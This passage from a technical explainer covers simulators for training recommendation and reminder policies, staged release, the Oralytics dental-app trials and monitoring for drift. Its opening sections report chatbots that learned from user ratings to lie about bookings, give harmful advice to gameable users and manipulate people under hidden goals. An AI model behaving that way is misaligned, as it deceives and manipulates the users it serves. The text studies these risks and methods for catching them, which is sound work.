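The usual safeguards did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began discouraging users from travelling instead. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before.

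Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that a policy will learn to exploit the weakness during training even if only a few people have it. Running the same experiment on real people would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

### Evidence from real people

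Later studies with people make the danger more plausible, although their chatbots were instructed to manipulate people and did not learn to do so from ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden goal, and the odds that they chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. An increase of that size would raise a 20% share to between 56% and 67%. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so training a program on their ratings would have done little to discourage the manipulation.

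The evidence on targeting is mixed. The same review reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, but that tailoring political messages to individuals added little. It also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict whether the attempts succeeded. The number of manipulative messages in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of the harm they would do.

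*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) casts doubt on dividing users into gullible and sensible ones. People's susceptibility varied with the wording, and appeals to authority or emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people recovered less after repeated exposure. A simulator in which a fixed 2% of users are gameable would miss people who are usually sensible but easily led after a bad day, as well as people whom the service itself had made more susceptible.

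To simulate people better, researchers would need records of real people changing their minds, and few exist. Many of the manipulation datasets listed in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) consist of film dialogue, reality television or text written by language models. A program can learn to recognise manipulation from such material, but not to predict how far a real listener's beliefs would move.

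Simulation is still the only safe place to let a program discover manipulation for itself, but this works only if the simulated people can change as real people do. Spotify's simpler clone responded to each song separately, so no playlist could alter its taste. A policy trained on such clones can't learn to profit from changing people, which is some protection. But the designer can't use them to find out whether the policy changes people by accident, as Carroll's short-term recommender did without planning ahead. Simulations can also raise false alarms, because language models often exaggerate the effects of messages. Manipulation in a simulation is a good reason to investigate before launch, but a clean result means little unless the simulated users could be manipulated.

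### Who decides which changes are harmful

A designer who wants to penalise harmful changes has to define which changes are harmful. A language app is meant to change people, and a user who comes to enjoy Chinese films has not been harmed, but judging the app by the user's initial preferences would penalise that change. The random recommender is a more flexible standard, but nobody has shown that the tastes people develop from random content are good for them. Carroll and colleagues offer both standards as cautious ways to flag a policy for investigation, and accept that these will sometimes penalise harmless policies.

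The weights given to the measures matter as much as the standards. Carroll and colleagues weighted engagement and the two preference measures equally. By their figures, a company that weighted engagement more than about 5.4 times as heavily as each of the others would choose the unpenalised recommender, even if it had all the measurements. If the company sets the weights in private, its users won't know it made this choice.

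Some researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. Under this definition, a lie about a booking is manipulation and a good argument that changes someone's mind is not, but other cases are hard to classify. For example, a reminder that a 60-day streak is about to end is true, but it may work mainly by making the user anxious.

A company could instead ask new users, before the policy has changed them, what they want the app to change, such as how often they practise, and what they want it to leave alone. People whom the policy has already changed may approve of the change because of the policy, and the participants with the hidden-goal advisers were content with bad advice. The company could then hold the policy to the new users' answers, and let them revise those answers after some time away from the app. This would sometimes be too strict, because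 people can't foresee every change they would welcome, but users would decide which changes are acceptable, rather than the company that profits from their engagement.

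## Moving from the simulator to real people

A simulator cannot include every way people will respond to a policy, let alone every way the policy will change them. The simulation lemma gives a usable bound on the damage only if the designer knows how large the simulator's errors are, and learning that takes real responses. A careful designer therefore releases a policy in stages, to find most faults while it reaches few people.

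| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting past interventions | The simulator gets a known effect wrong | Responses to actions nobody has tried |
| Running the policy in rival simulators | The policy depends on one doubtful assumption | A mistake that all the simulators share |
| Running silently beside the current policy | Late data, absurd numbers of messages, unfamiliar users | How people respond |
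| Small randomised trial | Common harms and quick effects | Rare harms, slow effects, influence between people |
| Gradual expansion | Rare harms, and effects that need many users | Changes that take years |
| Monitoring with a fallback | Breakdowns and visible drift | Changed responses to actions the policy never takes |

### Checks before release

To test a simulator on a past intervention, the designer fits it to all the records except those of the intervention, then uses it to predict what happened. Suppose the reminder service once raised its limit from two reminders a week to three, and users then completed 0.3 more lessons. A simulator that predicts a fall, as Meituan's standard model would have done for courier pay, fails the test, and the designer can reject it before a policy trained in it harms anyone. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because random guessing would get the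 direction right half the time, but it would get five out of five right only 3% of the time. Past interventions also tend to be milder than new ones, so a good prediction for a third weekly reminder is weak evidence that the simulator will be right about a seventh.

Testing a policy in simulators that make different assumptions shows which assumption is worth measuring. If the policy gains 0.2 lessons in a simulator where annoyance fades in two days but loses 0.4 in one where it takes two weeks, the designer should find out how quickly annoyance fades before sending anything.

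In a silent run, the new policy receives live data and records what it would have sent, while the old policy still makes every decision. The designer can also use these records to see how often the policies disagree and plan the trial accordingly. If they would treat only 5% of users differently, comparing all users dilutes the effect twentyfold and requires 400 times as many people. The designer can avoid this by enrolling only users for whom the policies disagree.

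### Trials and gradual expansion

The next step is to assign the new policy at random to a small group, with whatever consent and approval the law requires. The designer should write the stopping rules in advance. Someone who checks the results five times, each time by the usual 5% standard, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so early checks need stronger evidence. Stopping because of harm can require less evidence than declaring success, since stopping a good policy by mistake may delay it by a few weeks, but continuing a bad one can drive users away permanently.

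A small trial will often miss rare harms. If a policy seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has only a 26% chance of including a case. With 3,000 people the chance is 95%. Expanding the policy to 1%, then 5%, then 25% of users gives such cases time to appear, along with responses that spread by word of mouth, such as skipping a week to get a discount. The designer should keep some users on the old policy throughout, because otherwise a seasonal change could look like an effect of the new policy.

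### Building the Oralytics simulator

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. An electric toothbrush records their brushing, and a learning program decides twice a day whether to send a prompt. Its designers, some of whom also worked on HeartSteps, tested the program roughly in a simulator and left it to learn its final policy from real participants.

In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the simulator from an earlier 28-day study of 32 people. Participants each had 56 opportunities to brush their teeth and skipped about 40% of them. A single model for everyone produced too little variation, so they fitted a separate model to each person.

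Nobody in the earlier study had received a prompt, so the records contained no evidence about the effects of prompts. The researchers and their experts in dentistry and behaviour had to assume these effects, and made them about as large as those of ordinary influences, such as the time of day and the previous day's brushing. They then built four versions of the simulator, one for each combination of whether people responded to prompts alike or differently and whether their habits stayed steady or changed during the study.

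The researchers ran 100 simulated trials of each candidate program in each of the four versions. A simple linear model that pooled everyone's data did best in all of them, with an average of 101 to 111 seconds of brushing per session. The average was 4 to 6 seconds lower when the linear model learned about each person separately. Pooling helped even when the simulated people responded differently, because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn from. The linear model also beat a more realistic one, designed for data with many skipped sessions, but by less than a second, a difference that could be chance in any one version.

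Trella and colleagues also found that when they used the same 32 people's data for both the simulator and the program's starting estimates, the program did well without having to learn much. A designer who overlooked this could mistake good results from a circular test for evidence that the program learns.

Other choices came from practical limits. The team wanted to reward the quality of brushing, but the sensor data arrived reliably only if people plugged in the toothbrush's dock and stood near it. They rewarded brushing time instead, capped at 180 seconds. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) also subtracts a penalty from the reward the program learns from, but still judges the program by the original reward.

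Liao and colleagues used the HeartSteps simulator in a similar way, to choose the discount factor and to decide how quickly new data should change the estimate of delayed harm. If the first study had shown no clear effect of a feature, they set that feature's expected effect to zero and halved the uncertainty around it, so that only strong evidence would change the policy. But the service changes slightly from one trial to the next, so a simulator based on one trial doesn't exactly match the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the participants, technology and content changed across HeartSteps' four deployments.

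### Live monitoring and fallbacks

Oralytics also expanded gradually. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with ten people in spring 2023. The main trial began that September and enrolled 79 people, about five every two weeks, for 70 days each. The researchers had preregistered the program's design, and changing it freely would have compromised the trial, so they needed to prepare for failures beforehand.

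Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, sort problems by severity. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, can directly disrupt what participants receive. Yellow problems stop the learning program from working properly, and green ones only need documentation. Oralytics had three fallbacks:

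- Every morning, the server prepared a schedule for the rest of each participant's 70 days. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had saved.
- If the server could not prepare a schedule, it decided each prompt by coin toss.
- If new data were missing or malformed, the server stored what it had but did not learn from it.

The coin toss also kept the data usable for later analysis. The team needed all three fallbacks. The learning program was down for two days in November 2023, which affected 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, which affected 24. Their phones kept using the saved schedules.

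Other faults were harder to anticipate. Early in the trial, the server sent some participants blank schedules because it had not waited for all the schedules to be ready, and staff noticed that few people had any prompts. In MiWaves, a related trial of an app for reducing cannabis use, staff removed some fraudulent participants without notifying the learning program, and one participant then received the action meant for another. A rehearsal that simulated only brushing could not have found these faults, but a silent run on the actual servers and phones might have. No one detected too many or too few prompts, or probabilities outside the permitted range, in either trial.

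### What the trial found

A program that chooses partly at random can appear to have learned something purely by chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a check for this, developed using HeartSteps data from 91 users. Researchers rerun the trial many times in a simulator where messages have no advantage in the situation of interest. If the program often appears to learn just as much in those reruns, the original pattern may be due to chance.

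Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, applied the check to 16 situations, with a new simulator fitted to 72 participants. The evidence of learning held up in some of them:

- Prompts helped in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before.
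- Prompts did not help in the morning for people who already brushed nearly as long as recommended, had received more prompts and had opened the app.
- Prompts also seemed to help poor brushers in the morning after many recent prompts, but the program produced similar patterns when the simulated prompts had no advantage.

Pooling also did better in the new simulator, but by only 0.35 seconds. The earlier simulation had therefore identified the better option but apparently overstated how much it helped. The comparison is imperfect because the deployed program started with better estimates, which probably made learning from one person easier.

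The most serious fault was in the timing of prompts, which the app scheduled using the brushing times people reported when they joined. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, and the brushing came first in 47.6% of them. The original simulator generated how long people brushed but not when, so even thousands of simulated runs would not have revealed this problem. A silent run that compared planned prompts with actual brushing times would have revealed it.

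The researchers' remedy is to predict when each person will brush and send the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain. They tested it on the old records, in three simulators with different assumptions about how strongly prompts affect brushing times, and then in a new randomised trial. Among the first 20 people to finish the trial, the predicted time fell within the three hours before brushing on 58.8% of occasions, compared with 48.8% for the times people had reported. The gain on the old records was also about ten percentage points. With a five-hour window, the gain was roughly 13 to 16 points in the simulators and 14 in the trial.

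This close agreement is encouraging, but a prompt that leads someone to brush soon afterwards also makes its timing look better. Better timing also does not prove that people brush more. The first trial's main aim, according to its registry entry, was to find out whether sending a prompt improves brushing, but Trella and colleagues leave that analysis to separate work. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that everyone in the first trial received the app, so the trial cannot show how they would have brushed without it.

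### Drift that the policy's own data cannot reveal

Even perfect monitoring can miss a change in how people would respond to actions the policy never takes. Suppose a shop orders 50 sandwiches a day, which matches demand. If demand falls to 40, the shop will notice because ten sandwiches are left over. But if demand rises to 80, its records will still show 50 ordered and 50 sold, so refitting its simulator to those records every night won't reveal the increase.

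Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies for an operator with many such shops and a simulator fitted to old sales:

- Keep the policy that the simulator originally recommended.
- Refit the simulator to the policy's own data and follow its latest recommendation.
- Explore everywhere, trying other actions at any shop whenever the learning program chooses.
- Experiment on a sample, assigning other actions at random to some shops for a fixed period.

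They describe all four strategies as settings of one budget, which limits the expected loss from actions that the refitted simulator does not recommend. The budget is zero for the first two strategies, unlimited for exploring and finite for experimenting. The operator estimates the cost of a test by comparing simulator runs with and without it. If a one-day test of a larger order would leave 30 sandwiches unsold at each of ten shops, and each sandwich costs $2, the test costs $600. The real loss can exceed this estimate by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors, which is a problem because the operator runs the test out of doubt about the simulator.

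If nothing has changed since the simulator was accurate, no strategy can beat the policy originally trained in it on average. But if a change is hidden, the loss from never trying anything else can grow with the square of time. Suppose a larger order would initially earn a shop $20 a day less than its usual one, but improves by $1 for every day the shop keeps its usual order. Over 100 days, the best plan is to switch on day 60, when the larger order earns $40 a day more, and gain $1,600 over the remaining 40 days. Over 180 days, the best plan gains $6,400. A shop that only refits its simulator gains nothing, because its sales under the usual order never change and so don't reveal the improvement.

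Sometimes the operator can infer the change from data the policy already generates. If the operator knows how students and office workers each shop, and only the mix of customers has changed, sales at the usual order size may be enough to work out the new mix and therefore how much would sell with a larger order. If so, an experiment would cost money without improving the decision. Parikh and colleagues prove that an experiment can add value in two cases: when the existing data don't determine the best action, and when refitting is too slow to keep up with a continuing change.

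Detecting a hidden change also has a minimum cost. Suppose a method can detect the change only by trying the larger order, which loses at least $20 if nothing has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change and a 5% false-alarm rate, the method must have at least a 75% chance (80% minus 5%) of trying the order in an unchanged market, so its expected loss there is at least $15. Random variation in sales would make the loss much higher. A tight budget therefore also limits the chance of detecting a change.

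These results assume that one shop's action doesn't affect another's outcome, so they may not hold for shops that share customers or for users who talk to one another.

### The vending-machine results

Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. The operator chose among six order sizes for each machine. Demand changed faster in some scenarios than in others.

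When unsold stock stayed saleable for several days, mistakes cost little and extra data added little, so no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive but demand changed at only a few machines, refitting was enough. When those changes were hidden, refitting gained 12% to 18% unless they were very slow, while exploring did worse than leaving the policy alone.

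Experimenting did best when mistakes had serious consequences and the change was widespread. When the changes in the most affected zones were hidden, the median gain over the original policy was 72% for experimenting, 51% for refitting, 50% for Thompson sampling, and 35% for the other exploring method. Across all 25 scenarios with widespread changes and serious consequences for mistakes, an experimenting strategy came first in 16 and Thompson sampling in eight, although many leads were small.

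The strategies differed most when nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses. Experimenting usually lost about 2% of the original policy's value compared with refitting. Thompson sampling lost 87% to 96% of that value, and the other exploration method lost 16% to 30%. Experiments also helped little when changes in demand soon reversed. In a smaller fleet where demand reversed every 256 days, their lead over refitting fell to 2%.

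The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating the cost of each test, but not for choosing which tests to run. Choosing tests at random worked about as well in the scenarios with hidden, widespread changes. All of this evidence comes from one artificial market, so the percentages are no guide to what a real service would gain.

### When a small trial is worth its cost

The reminder service can make the same kind of decision with simple arithmetic. Suppose a new policy would reach 100,000 users for a year. If the simulator's prediction is right, the policy adds two lessons per user. If the prediction is wrong, the policy reduces the total by four lessons per user, because people turn off their reminders. A one-month trial on a small sample has a 90% chance of correctly showing whether the policy helps or harms, and costs as much as 10,000 lessons are worth. It also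 delays the launch, so a good policy provides only 11 months of benefit.

With a 70% chance that the simulator is right, launching immediately has an expected gain of

100,000 × (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4) = 20,000 lessons

Running the trial first, and launching only if it succeeds, has an expected gain of

100,000 × 11/12 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 4) − 10,000 = 94,500 lessons

The table shows how the decision changes with the designer's confidence. Keeping the old policy always scores zero.

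| Chance the simulator is right | Launch now | Trial first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 170,000 | 144,900 | Launch now |
| 70% | 20,000 | 94,500 | Trial first |
| 40% | −160,000 | 34,000 | Trial first |
| 20% | −280,000 | −6,300 | Keep the old policy |

The trial is the best choice when the chance is between about 23% and 89%. Designers tend to be overconfident about their own simulators, so anyone who claims 95% should have a simulator that has passed several tests on past interventions.

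The trial's value also depends on how much harm a wrong launch does. If a wrong launch took away only half a lesson per user, launching immediately would be better at 70%, with an expected gain of 125,000 lessons compared with 104,000 with the trial. The trial must also last long enough to detect the harm. If most people turn off their reminders in the third month, a one-month trial might be right only 60% of the time, and its expected gain would fall to 23,000 lessons, barely more than launching without it.

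### Simulations as advice

Some decisions cannot be tested on real people at all; a university, for example, cannot stage emergencies at random to compare evacuation plans. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency team. The team usually started from the previous year's plan and improved it by discussion. Together they developed a simulation of a graduation ceremony in which 13,000 language-model agents moved around and communicated during various emergencies.

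The team used the simulation to shape volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans, not to choose a policy or forecast how many people would get out. Li and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios that officials can check against reality and showing them early versions, even poor ones, because an expert who spots a mistake may mention something that no document records. They also found that the simulation and the officials' plans changed each other, so neither could be fixed in advance.

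The project shows that officials can come to trust such a simulation and use it, but not that the new procedures would save more people. Trust can also grow because a simulation is vivid, which was one of Baker's concerns about the computer models of the 1970s.

How much evidence an official should demand depends on the use. A scenario for training volunteers only has to be plausible and raise problems they might face. If a simulation is the reason for closing an exit or cutting a benefit, the official should ask for much more:

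- predictions of past interventions, made without access to the results and compared with a simple guess such as "no change";
- results under rival assumptions, including the most plausible one that would reverse the recommendation;
- separate results for each group that the policy affects, with the number of real people behind them;
- a comparison with the current policy on real people, including its uncertainty and how long it lasted;
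- a written rule for stopping, and a fallback that staff have already tried.

An emergency team can't run the comparison on real people, but it can time a drill and check whether the simulation predicted which exits became crowded. This is only a partial test, because people in a drill know they are safe.
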